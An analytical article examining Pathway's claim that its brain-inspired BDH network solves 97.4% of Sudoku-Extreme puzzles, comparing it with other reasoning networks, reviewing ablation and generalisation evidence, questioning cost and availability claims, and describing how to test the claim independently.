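| LDT | 800,000 | 1,000 | 99.999% | Up to 10,000 rounds of search | May 2026, since revised |
| Sotaku v2 | 800,000 | 2.7 million | 98.96% | One run | October 2026 |

Two of GRAM's entries are partly inferred. Its parameter count comes from tests on other kinds of puzzle, and its number of training puzzles is based on the assumption that it used the same set as TRM. The networks with 1,000 training puzzles were also trained on altered copies of them. Some scores come from samples of the test set. Dillon's, for example, are based on 38,400 puzzles.

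### Which scores are comparable

Accuracy depends heavily on the number of training puzzles. HRM scores 55% after training on 1,000 puzzles, but Wang and colleagues describe its accuracy as near-perfect after training on the full set. Training on millions of Sudokus covers far more of the situations that can arise in the test. Altered copies of the training puzzles make up for only part of the difference, since they require the same reasoning as the originals.

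Glass and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they retrained several competing networks on the same 1,000 puzzles. One was the Recursive Stem Model, which Navid Hakimi had reported at 97.5% after training it on about 3.8 million puzzles. With only 1,000, it solved every training puzzle but only about 20% of the test puzzles. Another network scored 96.6% with 5,000 training puzzles but 73.6% with 1,000. Glass and colleagues also gave the networks less computation than some of the original tests did, so the number of puzzles may not explain the whole drop.

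The blank in BDH's row is therefore a serious problem. A score of 97.4% would be strong evidence that BDH learns efficiently if it was trained on 1,000 puzzles, but if it was trained on millions, its result would be close to Hakimi's and lower than Sotaku's.

The amount of computation in the test matters too, even without a search or several attempts. The network that Glass and colleagues developed, a simplified TRM, improves steadily with more rounds:

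| Rounds per puzzle | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

All four scores come from the same trained networks. A fair comparison would therefore give each network a similar amount of computation. It would also separate networks that work alone from those that rely on a search program. LDT's 99.988% is the combined result of its network and search program, while TRM's 87.4% comes from a network alone.

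It is unclear from Pathway's statements which group BDH belongs to. LDT also doesn't use "solution backtracking", because it restarts instead, and GRAM would meet the "top-1" rule, because it submits a single answer after voting over 20 attempts. If the BDH Sudoku system ranks several candidate answers, as BDH-CQ does, its score belongs with those of networks that make several attempts.

### Where 97.4% stood in March 2026

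Dillon's results from January are the best benchmark for Pathway's claim. The highest score, 97.3% with eight altered versions of each puzzle, is 0.1 percentage points below BDH's. With 38,400 test puzzles, the sampling error of Dillon's figure is about 0.08 points, so the two scores are practically equal. Dillon's network has 7 million parameters and trained on a single consumer graphics card.

Ren and Liu's paper on their improved HRM first appeared in January, but the 96.9% score is from a version dated 24 March, a week after Pathway's post. The January version may have given a different figure. That uncertainty makes little difference to the ranking, because Dillon had already reported the same score with one run per puzzle.

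Two more results came out in March. Hakimi's 97.5% was slightly higher than Pathway's figure, but it is unclear which came first. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a network that solved 93.73% of 9 × 9 puzzles and got 97.58% of the blank cells right. If Pathway's 97.4% is cell accuracy, BDH might be closer to this network than to Dillon's. The same paper also reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, scored about 22% on a small sample of 9 × 9 Sudokus, so even then the 0% in Pathway's table was not true of every language model.

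BDH was therefore among the best published networks in March, but not clearly ahead of the others. Its score differed from that of the best comparable network by about a tenth of a percentage point. Readers could not tell this from Pathway's post, and the gap between 0% and 97.4% makes the result look like a breakthrough.

### Where it stands now

Many networks have since passed 97.4%. The noisy TRM and Equilibrium Reasoners did so in May, and *Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) reported 99.5% in June for a network with 7 million parameters. That network starts from random noise and repeatedly feeds its latest draft back into itself, much as TRM does.

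Most of the network's accuracy came from how it was trained. With ordinary training, it solved about 33% of the puzzles because it became increasingly confident in wrong grids. Helbling and colleagues then trained it on drafts it had produced over several steps, so it learned to correct its own mistakes. This raised the average over three training runs to 99.2%.

Huang and colleagues report a score of 99.8% for Equilibrium Reasoners, while Helbling and colleagues measured a peak of 98.7%. Both are higher than BDH's 97.4%. Glass and colleagues also list a 99.90% result by Drozdova and colleagues.

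In November, *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) described a network that solves all 422,786 test puzzles. The paper compares this result with the noisy TRM's 98.75%, which it gives as the best score for a reasoning model trained in the usual way, but that figure was already out of date.

At these accuracy levels, a small difference in percentage means a large difference in the number of failures. On the full public test set, a network with BDH's accuracy would leave about 11,000 puzzles unsolved, while LDT leaves about 50 with its smaller search budget.

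BDH's rank among networks of its kind depends on the details missing from its row of the table. If it trained on 1,000 puzzles and made one run at each test puzzle, it would beat every network in the table that did the same. If it made several attempts at each puzzle, it would rank below the noisy TRM and Equilibrium Reasoners. If it trained on millions of puzzles, the closest comparison would be Sotaku v2, which has 800,000 parameters and scored 1.6 percentage points higher.

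## Whether the brain-like design explains the score

Several networks without BDH's brain-like features match or beat BDH's score, so those features aren't necessary for solving Sudoku-Extreme. They could still be the reason BDH does well, which is how Pathway presents the result.

### Pathway's explanation and the missing experiment

Pathway describes BDH as a network of sparse, non-negative neurons that interact only locally and store memory as Hebbian updates. Computer Weekly repeats the company's belief that the future belongs to systems that "reason natively", by which the company means latent reasoning.

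Researchers usually test such an explanation with an ablation, in which they remove one feature, retrain the system in the same way, and measure how much the score falls. Pathway doesn't appear to have published any ablation of the BDH Sudoku system.

A fair test of the Hebbian memory would replace it with ordinary attention and keep the training puzzles, number of parameters and number of rounds the same. Deleting it would not show whether the Hebbian form has any special value. In the published language model, the memory is also the attention, the only way one position receives information from another. Without it, the model could no longer use the rest of a cell's row to fill in that cell, and the score would collapse either way. Sparsity is easier to test, because Pathway could replace the ReLU step with a function that leaves most neurons active.

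Of BDH's brain-like features, local interaction between neurons is the least likely to explain the score. Neurons interact locally in the graph version of BDH, but in the GPU version they all share one message. If the Sudoku system uses the GPU version, as Pathway's published language models do, local interaction can't have produced its score.

Pathway's own description also includes a rival explanation, that BDH solves Sudokus "through iterative latent reasoning", which is repeated computation on an internal state. HRM and TRM work this way too, without Hebbian memory. Both explanations predict a high score, so the 97.4% result doesn't show which is correct.

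### Removing the repetition

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, comes closest to the missing experiment. It compares four networks of 25 to 28 million parameters, each trained on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and their altered copies, then tested on the same 500 puzzles. A plain transformer that applied its eight layers once solved at most 0.4%, or two puzzles. A recurrent transformer of the same size, which updated its state 16 times, solved 51.4%, and a variant that shares its parameters between layers solved 48.4%.

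The fourth network, a GRU, solved none. A GRU is an older kind of recurrent network that reads the grid one cell at a time, updating its state after each, but never returns to revise the whole grid. BDH's language models also build up a state along the input, in their Hebbian memory, but they repeat their layers as well. The GRU's failure suggests that the repeating layers matter more for Sudoku, but only weakly, because a GRU is much simpler than BDH.

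The 51.4% is also flattering because it comes from the best of four saved copies of the network. The other three solved between 25.4% and 34.4%, which is still far more than the plain transformer solved.

A network that repeats its layers 16 times also does about 16 times as much computation, so these results don't show whether the repetition itself helps. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports experiments that separate the two. LDT's network normally runs four layers 16 times before the search program makes its next guess. The researchers cut this to one round, then tried to make up for the loss with more training, more layers or wider layers:

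| Network | Parameters | Layers passed through | Training computation | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 16 rounds | 0.8 million | 64 | 1× | 99.9% |
| 4 layers, 1 round | 0.8 million | 4 | 0.06× | 47.9% |
| 4 layers, 1 round, trained longer | 0.8 million | 4 | 1× | 89.2% |
| 4 layers, 1 round, trained longer still | 0.8 million | 4 | 4× | 96.6% |
| 4 wider layers, 1 round | 3.2 million | 4 | 0.95× | 61.5% |
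| 16 layers, 1 round | 3.2 million | 16 | 1× | 99.7% |

The fall from 99.9% to 47.9% overstates the effect of repetition, because the second network also received much less training computation. With equal training computation, the gap is about ten points. The most informative comparison is in the last two rows, where both networks have 3.2 million parameters but the deep one solves almost everything and the wide one doesn't. The score apparently depends on how many steps of computation follow one another, and repetition lets a network run many steps with few parameters.

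All of these networks also use LDT's search program, which can compensate for a weak network by making more guesses. The first network in the table needed 3.9 calls per solved puzzle, and the second needed 169. Without the search, the shallow networks would do far worse.

Wang and colleagues had already found something similar with ordinary transformers trained on the full set of Sudokus, where adding layers helped and widening them didn't.

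### Removing the hierarchy

HRM is a useful precedent because its developers also drew on the brain. Wang and colleagues based its fast and slow modules on regions of the cortex that work at different speeds, and the network became widely known as a brain-inspired success.

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, examined that explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It confirmed that HRM does well for its size, scoring 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer came within about five points of HRM without being tuned for the task. HRM also used more computation, which may account for part of the difference.

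The outer loop, which feeds the network's state back in for another round, mattered much more. One round of revision raised the score by 13 points compared with none, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Much of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one during the test scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

These are visual puzzles, and the balance may be different for Sudoku, where Glass and colleagues' network kept improving with more rounds in the test. But the finding about hierarchy also holds for Sudoku. In *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, Ge and Liao (2026) describe how they and Tomaso Poggio replaced HRM's two modules with a single stack of eight layers, applied repeatedly. The single stack did about as well as HRM.

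Ge and Liao also report that Liao and Poggio found a simpler feature that does matter. A recurrent network with only one state matched TRM on Sudoku if it received its starting state again at every step, and did much worse if it didn't. Without that repeated input, a network can lose information about the original problem after many updates.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* also offers some evidence on sparsity. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a network's activity as a few active "features" out of thousands. If HRM relied on a small set of important features, removing the 50 most active ones should lower its accuracy more than removing 50 at random. Removing the most active features lowered cell accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing random ones lowered it by 3.4. This suggests that HRM's computation is spread widely across its state, and that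 a network can solve about half of these puzzles without the kind of sparse code that Pathway emphasises. Such a code might still help a network that has one.

### Reasoning or guessing

Repetition doesn't guarantee reasoning in the ordinary sense. Ren and Liu gave HRM completed grids with just one row or one cell blanked out. It kept the correct answer through all its rounds on only about 75% of these puzzles. On some, it reached the correct answer and then changed it. On others, it was wrong in every round even though only one digit was missing, which is possible because HRM writes out all 81 cells and can overwrite the clues.

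Their explanation involves fixed points, states that a further update leaves unchanged. HRM's training shortcut, which traces the error through only the last step, assumes that the correct solution is one:

```
z* = F(z*, x)
dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ ≈ ∂F/∂θ
```

Here *x* is the puzzle, *F* is one round of HRM, *z*\* is the solved state and θ is the set of parameters. *J* measures how much a small change in the state alters the next state. The training program can use the exact formula to calculate how the solved state moves when a parameter changes. If *J* is close to zero, the effect of the last step alone (∂*F*/∂θ) is nearly the same and takes much less computation.

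The square-root rule from earlier satisfies both conditions. To find √*a*, the rule replaces *x* with the average of *x* and *a*/*x*. √*a* is a fixed point of this rule, and *J* is exactly zero there. When *a* is 2, the full formula and the shortcut both give about 0.354 as the rate at which the answer grows with *a*.

HRM often fails the first condition on easy puzzles. Its training set has no nearly finished grids, so it meets them only when its own earlier rounds produce them, which happens late in training. Ren and Liu added a simplified copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and the score on Sudoku-Extreme rose as well. They then combined this change with the two kinds of voting described earlier:

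| Voting in the test | Original training | With simplified puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Over ten saved copies of the network | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Over relabelled versions of the puzzle | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The simplified puzzles raise the score by about 5 points without voting and 11.5 points with both kinds of voting. The causes of a high score can therefore reinforce each other, so no single percentage describes how much each contributes.

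Voting helps because HRM can settle on a wrong grid. Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in every row, column and box, and examined one puzzle in which HRM was stuck for several rounds. Moving from the wrong grid towards the right one increased the number of repeats slightly before reducing it to zero, so a network that only makes small improvements would stay on the wrong grid.

They conclude that HRM guesses. Ge and Liao say that it refines its answer, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reaches a similar conclusion. Part of the disagreement comes from averaging, because the average error falls gradually even if each puzzle is solved suddenly, in a different round. But HRM's state contains a draft of a particular solution. When the researchers replaced the slow state with another puzzle's in the last round, cell accuracy fell by 67 points and the output moved towards the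 other puzzle's solution. "Guessing" fairly describes how HRM moves between drafts, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the digits are random.

Ren and Liu's result bears on Pathway's explanation because they didn't change HRM's architecture. The same design scored 55.0% or 96.9% depending on its training data and the number of votes, and the higher score is half a point below BDH's. A small change in training made an even larger difference for LDT. When its developers dropped the extra penalty for removing a correct digit, a network with the same architecture solved 25.6% of the puzzles instead of 99.9%.

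### A brain theory that solves every puzzle

The best evidence that an idea about the brain can help with Sudoku comes from He and Wu, whose network solves the whole public test set. They start from a theory of inhibition in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In their account, an inhibitory neuron represents a rule. While the rule is broken, the neuron's inhibition grows until it suppresses one of the neurons breaking the rule.

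The Sudoku network has 729 units, one for each digit in each cell, and each cell has exactly one active unit. It learns the rules without backpropagation, by counting across 1,000 solved grids to find which pairs of units are never active together and which groups always have exactly one active unit. This gives 7,290 forbidden pairs and 243 groups (nine digits in each of 27 rows, columns and boxes), which exactly match the rules of Sudoku.

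To solve a puzzle, the network fills the blanks at random and then goes through them repeatedly, giving each cell the digit with the highest input:

```
input to a = Σ w − Σ (fixed + rising) × x
```

The first sum covers the groups that contain unit *a*. A group's *w* increases while the group has no active unit and decreases while it has more than one. The second sum covers the units that clash with *a*, where *x* is 1 for an active unit and 0 otherwise. Each clash has a fixed penalty of 1 per rule broken, plus a second penalty that grows by about 1 per sweep through the grid while the clash lasts. The *w* values and growing penalties fade slowly once the rules hold.

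Suppose a cell contains a 4 that clashes with one other 4, and its best alternative is a 2 that would clash with two other 2s. Each clash breaks one rule, and we ignore *w* for simplicity. With fixed penalties, the 4 has a penalty of 1 and the 2 has a penalty of 2, so the cell keeps the 4 forever, even if the real mistake is one of the other 2s. With rising penalties, the penalty for the 4 grows to 2 after one sweep and 3 after two, so the cell switches to 2. Penalties then build up on the clashing 2s until one of them changes. This prevents a wrong grid from remaining stable, a protection that HRM lacks.

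Only the search's starting point and the order in which it visits the cells are random, and it keeps no list of guesses to undo. The median puzzle takes about 50,000 cell updates, or nearly 900 sweeps through a typical puzzle's 56 blanks. All but 27 of the 422,786 puzzles finished within two million updates, and those 27 needed longer runs.

He and Wu also carried out the kind of ablation that is missing for BDH. On 1,000 test puzzles, each version had the same learned rules and a limit of two million updates:

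| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Complete network | 100% |
| Changing group values only | 91.8% |
| Rising pair penalties only | 62.5% |
| Random noise instead of both | 24.2% |
| Fixed penalties only | 0% |
| Breakout, a search method from 1993 | 37.3% |

The changing penalties clearly account for the network's performance, but breakout complicates the link to the brain because it also increases the penalties for broken rules over time. He and Wu acknowledge this relationship and note that economists have long used the same mathematics to describe prices that rise while demand exceeds supply. An idea from a theory of the cortex can work well even if the cortex doesn't use it. The network also suits Sudoku unusually well because it stores its knowledge as rules about what must never occur together.

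He and Wu's result gives Pathway's case some support because it shows that brain-inspired design can produce an excellent Sudoku solver. But it doesn't show that BDH's features do so, because the mechanisms are different. In both networks, a connection changes when two neurons are active together. In BDH, the stronger connection helps one neuron reactivate the other, whereas in He and Wu's network it makes them suppress each other. BDH's permanent connections could in principle turn the memory signal into inhibition, but Pathway hasn't shown that this happens when BDH solves a Sudoku. He and Wu's network also needs hundreds of sweeps, so its success depends partly on repeated computation.

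### Which causes have support

The experiments provide evidence that a long sequence of computation contributes to high Sudoku scores, whether a network repeats its layers or has more of them. They also provide evidence that it helps to train a network to handle partly solved and incorrect grids and, in systems that do so, to make several attempts at each puzzle. Pathway says BDH uses repeated computation. It hasn't disclosed how it trained BDH or how many attempts the model made at each puzzle, so these factors could explain much of the 97.4% or very little.

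No one has tested how much sparse activity and Hebbian memory contribute to BDH's score. They may contribute little, as HRM's hierarchy did despite sounding just as plausible. They could also be essential, like He and Wu's penalties, whose removal reduced their system's score to zero. Pathway could find out by retraining its Sudoku system with ordinary attention and dense activity.

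## Whether skill at Sudoku carries over to other problems

In its March post, Pathway describes many workflows in medicine, law, operations and planning as "constraint problems in disguise". A doctor choosing a therapy has to consider side effects, drug interactions and the patient's history, and a city preparing for an emergency has to allocate limited staff while roads close and the weather changes. Pathway states that its approach generalises to such problems, but offers only "early signs" as evidence. It says skill at abstract constraint problems "appears to help" with strategy and planning, without naming a task or giving a score.

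Pathway also claims that BDH can learn a new game in 20 minutes and that it could make reasoning about ten times cheaper. Pathway provides no experiment to support the first claim, and the only measurements for the second come from BDH-CQ.

### A rota for three nurses

A small example shows how far the comparison with Sudoku holds. Suppose a hospital ward needs one nurse for each day and night shift from Friday to Sunday. Ana, Ben and Cleo must each work two of the six shifts, but not two in a row.

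So far, this is much like a Sudoku. The manager fills six blanks according to fixed rules, and anyone can check the result. The main difference is that there are 30 valid rotas, whereas each Sudoku-Extreme puzzle has only one solution. If Ben can't work nights, eight of those rotas remain.

In all eight rotas, Ana and Cleo share the three nights, so one of them has to work two. The rules allow either, but the manager may have a reason to choose between them, such as Ana having worked the extra night last weekend or Cleo wanting the extra pay. The manager then needs the best rota and not just a valid one, which makes this an optimisation problem. Pathway's own examples also involve optimisation, since doctors "balance" benefits against side effects and operations teams "optimize" schedules.

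Then Cleo calls in sick for the whole weekend. Ana and Ben can cover only four of the six shifts, so no valid rota exists. The manager could let them work three shifts each, with Ben on days and Ana on nights, or could pay for an agency nurse. To choose, the manager needs information that wasn't in the original problem, such as the ward's budget and how tired Ana is. A network trained only on solvable Sudokus has not been trained to choose which rule to relax.

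A hospital rota is also harder to check than a Sudoku solution. A program can confirm that the rota follows the written rules, but not that one nurse will be enough on Saturday night, because that depends on how many patients arrive. Even if few patients came, that wouldn't prove the decision was right.

Medicine and law differ from Sudoku even more. A rule against combining two drugs is like a Sudoku rule, but a doctor can only estimate how well a drug will work for a particular patient. In a legal dispute, the two sides may disagree about what a rule means or whether it applies.

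*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* makes a more careful version of Pathway's argument. It acknowledges that puzzles leave out much of the uncertainty, social interaction and moral ambiguity of real problems, but argues that they isolate a structure many of those problems share. The rota has this structure, since finding a valid arrangement for 300 nurses is a hard constraint problem, and a good solver would help. But conventional programs already solve constraint and scheduling problems, and they can handle preferences by adding a penalty for each one that isn't met. A high Sudoku score doesn't show that BDH would improve on these programs, or that it could handle the parts of the job that Sudoku leaves out.

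### From one puzzle size to another

A network that had learned the general idea of Sudoku should be able to solve a smaller puzzle. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* tests this on three recurrent networks that were trained only on 9 × 9 puzzles and then given other sizes without further training. For comparison, the language model GPT-OSS-20B also attempted the 4 × 4 puzzles.

| Model | 4 × 4 solved | 4 × 4 blanks right | 16 × 16 solved | 16 × 16 blanks right |
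|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0% | 29% | Can't run | Can't run |
| TRM (version with attention) | 0% | 46% | Can't run | Can't run |
| Symbol-equivariant network | 95.5% | 99.2% | 0% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 100% | No answers | No answers |

On the small puzzles, HRM did little better than random guessing, which would get 25% of the blanks right. The researchers conclude that HRM and TRM never learned the rules themselves. The two networks may instead have learned rules tied to a particular layout, such as which nine cells form the top left box. Neither network can accept larger puzzles, because each learns a separate list of numbers for each digit and has none for a 10.

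The symbol-equivariant network represents every digit with the same list of numbers and tracks where each digit occurs. This lets it accept new symbols, and it filled in far more of the 16 × 16 blanks correctly than the roughly 6% expected by chance. But it solved none of the 216 puzzles of that size and none of the 42 puzzles at 25 × 25.

LDT did better on larger puzzles when the increase in size was small. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports a test on Snowflake Sudoku, where a puzzle's size is its number of hexagons. An LDT trained on puzzles with six to eight hexagons solved 99.4% of those with nine or ten, but only 78.9% without its search program.

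Another LDT, trained on puzzles with four to six hexagons, solved 77.2% of puzzles with seven to ten hexagons. It gave a wrong answer for 15.8% and no answer for the rest. That is a serious loss of reliability for a system that almost never gives a wrong answer on ordinary Sudokus. In practice, it could matter more than the drop in puzzles solved, because users can deal with a missing answer more easily than a wrong one.

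These tests still use the same kind of puzzle at a different size. For another kind, researchers normally train a new network. The symbol-equivariant design, for example, solves 88.8% of a set of difficult mazes after training on mazes. For this, its developers had to drop the equal treatment of symbols that had helped with Sudoku, because a wall and a starting point aren't interchangeable.

LDT's results on the same mazes are closer to the rota problem, because a maze can have millions of equally short routes. LDT solved 99.0% of the test mazes when trained on one correct route per maze, and 99.8% when trained on a sample of 512 routes per maze. Nearly all its wrong answers reached the goal but were slightly longer than necessary, most often by two steps. Such routes would be good enough for many purposes, unlike a Sudoku solution with two wrong digits.

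In all these cases, the design and training method carry over to new problems much better than the trained skill does. The same may be true of BDH, but that is a weaker claim than that a system good at Sudoku is therefore good at strategy.

### When the rules have to be inferred

Pathway's target fields often require a model to work out the rules. The ARC-AGI puzzles test a simple form of this, because each has its own hidden rule.

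LDT does much worse on ARC-AGI, where a basic adaptation levels off at about 36% even with longer searches. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* attributes this to the part of the network that detects contradictions. That part can learn what a broken rule looks like from 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, but in ARC-AGI the rule changes with every task, so the network can't reliably distinguish good guesses from bad ones.

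BDH-CQ is the nearest published evidence on whether BDH's skill at Sudoku carries over to other problems. It solved 118 of the 400 tasks (29.5%) in the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. Because it was trained on ARC-style tasks, this result shows what the architecture can learn, but not whether skill at Sudoku transfers.

HRM and TRM score higher than BDH-CQ on ARC-AGI-1, at 40.3% and 44.6%. However, their training includes the worked examples from the test tasks, so a new task requires more training. BDH-CQ receives those examples only at test time, and its parameters stay fixed. Engdahl and colleagues are right to present this as an advantage, because a user with a new problem could give the model a few examples and get an answer in about a second.

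The audit by outside co-authors confirms the score but can't show how the system reaches it. Pathway also quotes Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, who replicated the result, but the same announcement lists him among the company's investors and advisors. Live Science calls the results independently verified, which overstates how independent the people who checked them were from Pathway.

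The controlled tests are more informative than the overall score. After training the model, Engdahl and colleagues generated new tasks, each with three worked examples, and made the test cases progressively larger than the examples.

| Task | Range in the examples | Result on larger cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a line to the edge of the grid | 1 to 3 cells | All correct, up to 8 cells |
| Copy a pattern to marked places | 1 or 2 copies | All correct, up to 4 copies |
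| Sort bars by height | 2 to 4 bars | 29 of 36 with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven, 1 of 24 with eight |
| Recolour cells that lie inside every nested frame | 1 to 3 frames | Nearly all correct with four frames, 29 of 36 with five |

Copying and extending a line repeat the same local step, but to sort bars the model must compare them all and build a new arrangement. At eight bars, only three of the 24 answers had the right dimensions. In a follow-up test, the model sorted none of 24 sets of eight bars after seeing only short examples, but 13 after seeing one example with eight bars. It therefore had some trouble both with going beyond its examples and with long sorting tasks in general.

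Other tests are closer to workplace rules. In one, a marker in the corner of the grid determined which of two rules to apply. The model solved all 40 control tasks, in which the marker varied but the rule didn't. It solved 68 of the 120 tasks in which it had to use the marker to choose the rule. A rota often depends on such conditions. For example, a ward may need a second nurse only when it has more than 20 patients.

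In another test, the number of markers determined how far an object should move down. The model solved 12 of 40 tasks when that number had appeared in the examples and none of 120 when it hadn't, even when the new number lay between two from the examples. The model apparently hadn't learned the general rule.

The model also struggled with chains of dependent objects, although Pathway says its approach handles dependent steps well. Its success rate fell from 80% when one object rested on another to 27.5% in chains of eight. It solved all 40 tasks with three objects that moved independently. Longer chains also contain more objects, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of dependence from the effect of having more objects.

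These results come from narrow families of artificial tasks, and scores can depend heavily on how the tasks are constructed. BDH-CQ solved 80% to 100% of the gravity tasks that people wrote by hand but only 2.9% of those that GPT-5.6 wrote. Failure on one family is therefore weak evidence about a whole skill. Even so, the overall pattern doesn't support the idea that BDH has a general ability to reason under constraints.

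### Learning a game in 20 minutes

Pathway's claim about learning new games is hard to assess because the March post doesn't name a game, define "advanced beginner", or give the hardware or the number of practice games. A computer might play a simple game thousands of times in 20 minutes. Reaching that level after thousands of games would be far less impressive than reaching it after ten.

BDH-CQ gives good evidence that a BDH model can learn some rules quickly within a task. In one test, each task had its own colour code, such as red for blue and green for yellow, which the model had to learn from examples and apply to new sequences. The codes had up to eight colour pairs, and the model got all 96 answers right.

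Pathway goes further in its claim about games, saying that BDH improves through repeated attempts and retains what it learns. Engdahl and colleagues ran BDH-CQ on the public ARC-AGI-1 set a second time at the same setting, and it gave the same answers as before on all 419 test inputs. This repeatability is useful for an audit, but it also means that the first run didn't improve the second. The Sudoku system or an unpublished model might behave differently.

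*Pathway's BDH*, a promotional page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, nevertheless presents lasting learning as an existing feature. It describes BDH as updating its connections as new information arrives and refining its knowledge over time instead of starting over for each task, but it cites no experiment either.

### A tenfold saving in computation

The best evidence for cheaper reasoning is Pathway's comparison of BDH-CQ with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, at its low reasoning setting. Luna solved 34.2% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks at $0.040 each. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, to about $0.008 per task. BDH-CQ costs $0.0007 per task, which is about 11 times cheaper, and it is about ten times cheaper per solved task.

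This comparison has a concrete basis, unlike the "10x lower" in the March table, but it mixes two kinds of cost. BDH-CQ's figure covers only its time on a rented chip, while Luna's is a retail price that may also cover idle hardware, staff and profit. The difference in computation could be smaller or larger than the difference in dollars.

Engdahl and colleagues also give two different costs for the same score. Their main result puts the cost at $0.0007 for each of the 118 solved tasks, but a later comparison of effort settings puts it at $0.00265. They don't explain the difference. At the higher figure, BDH-CQ would be only about three times cheaper per task than Luna.

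The models also do different jobs. Luna is a general-purpose language model, while BDH-CQ handles only small coloured grids, and specialised models are often cheaper whatever their architecture. To show that BDH itself saves computation, Pathway would need to train a transformer of similar size on the same ARC-style data, let it reason without writing text, and compare the two at equal accuracy. Engdahl and colleagues do not report this comparison.

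AWS's page extends the claim to training, citing a "10x improvement in efficiency" across both training and use, but gives no measurement for this. Savings on one visual test can't establish a tenfold reduction for reasoning in general, especially since BDH-CQ fails to solve about 70% of the test's tasks. Live Science notes that many other models score much higher. Pathway might need a larger model or more rounds of computation to match them, and either would reduce the saving.

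### The commercial model

Pathway has promised AWS customers a commercial BDH model in 2026. As of early December, there is no sign of a public launch.

Pathway's statements about availability have been confusing. In December 2025, it announced that BDH "is available through AWS", with its first design partnerships starting late that year. On a page that appeared after the Sudoku post, AWS also describes the technology as accessible today, but it tells customers to email Pathway and offers AWS-backed programmes for trying the model. This suggests that some companies may have private access, but not that anyone can buy and test the model.

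In August 2026, Pathway hired Adam Kurzrok as chief product officer. His duties include deciding how a BDH-based model "gets packaged, evaluated, and used at scale", so the company was evidently still working out what to sell. Sacra reported that month that BDH had no public pricing. In September, AWS's *Pathway’s brain-inspired architecture development on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, whose three authors include a Pathway employee, directed readers who wanted to try BDH to technical documents and sample code.

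According to AWS's earlier page, BDH "automates" quarter-end accounting for a global company, processes medical insurance claims and suggests treatment options based on patient histories. The page uses the present tense, as if these systems were already running, but gives no customer names, error rates, savings or dates. The examples may be real trials or just illustrations of what Pathway hopes to sell.

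Pathway names some customers but doesn't say which product they use, and none of them appears to have published a result for BDH. The customer list therefore doesn't settle whether BDH's skill at Sudoku carries over to other problems.

Pathway was more careful about timing in its August announcement of the BDH-CQ results than in its March post. In August it said that BDH will support uses such as responding to cyberattacks and running industrial operations once the model's abilities extend to harder tests, including mathematics and later versions of ARC-AGI. The outside checks so far concern BDH-CQ's scores on visual puzzles. No customer or independent researcher appears to have published a test of BDH on a rota, a treatment plan, a legal case or a supply chain.

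## How to check the claim independently

An outsider with access to the BDH Sudoku system could measure its score directly. Without access, the best option is to train another BDH network on the same puzzles. That would show how well the architecture suits Sudoku, but it couldn't confirm or refute Pathway's figure.

### Choosing the puzzles

A tester with access to BDH can send it puzzles from the public Sudoku-Extreme test set as well as newly generated ones. The public set allows comparison with other networks, but its solutions are public too, so Pathway may have trained BDH on them. New puzzles avoid that problem but may be easier or harder. To check for a difference in difficulty, the tester can also run a network with a known score, such as Sotaku v2, on both sets. If BDH's score drops on the new puzzles and Sotaku's doesn't, Pathway probably trained BDH on the old ones.

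Pathway shouldn't choose the puzzles or know in advance which ones the tester will use. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* describes a good way to keep the selection fixed. The researchers shuffled all 422,786 test puzzles once, using a recorded random seed, so that every network received them in the same order. They checked the list against a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit. A tester could also publish the hash before the test and the list afterwards, to prove that nobody swapped puzzles after seeing the results.

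### Finding leaked puzzles

Even if Pathway's training set contains none of the test puzzles, it might contain equivalent puzzles. The public split rules this out, but Pathway may have made its own split.

Such leaks are hard to see because a puzzle has so many equivalent versions. The earlier figure of 1.2 trillion is the product of 6⁴ ways to arrange the rows (6 orders for the three bands and 6 for the rows within each band), another 6⁴ for the columns, 2 for reflecting the grid across its diagonal, and 9! for relabelling the digits. *Nest graphs and minimal complete symmetry groups for magic Sudoku variants* (Arnold, Field and colleagues, 2013) cites the same count from earlier work.

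A tester can reduce every puzzle to a standard form instead of searching for a trillion versions of each one. SudokuWiki's *Sudoku Min-Lex* explains the usual method, which treats a puzzle as an 81-digit number and finds the smallest number among all its equivalent versions. Two puzzles are equivalent if their standard forms match.

With zeros for blanks, the 4 × 4 puzzle from earlier is 1000 0020 0300 0004. Every equivalent version has one clue in each row, so the smallest possible first row is 0001. The clues in the first two rows are always in different boxes, so the smallest possible second row is 0200. Continuing in this way gives the standard form, 0001 0200 0030 4000, which is the mirror image of the original. Swapping the 1 with the 4 in the original and then swapping the top two rows produces 0020 4000 0300 0001, which looks like a new puzzle but has the same standard form. Open-source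 code such as *sudoku 0.8.0* can find the standard form of full-size puzzles.

This check misses puzzles that have different clues but the same solution, so the tester should compare the standard forms of the solutions as well. There are 5,472,730,538 essentially different completed grids. If the solutions were random, a training set of 3.8 million puzzles would cover at most 0.07% of them, and about 300 of the 422,786 test puzzles would share a solution with a training puzzle by chance. If many more do, the tester should also report the score without them.

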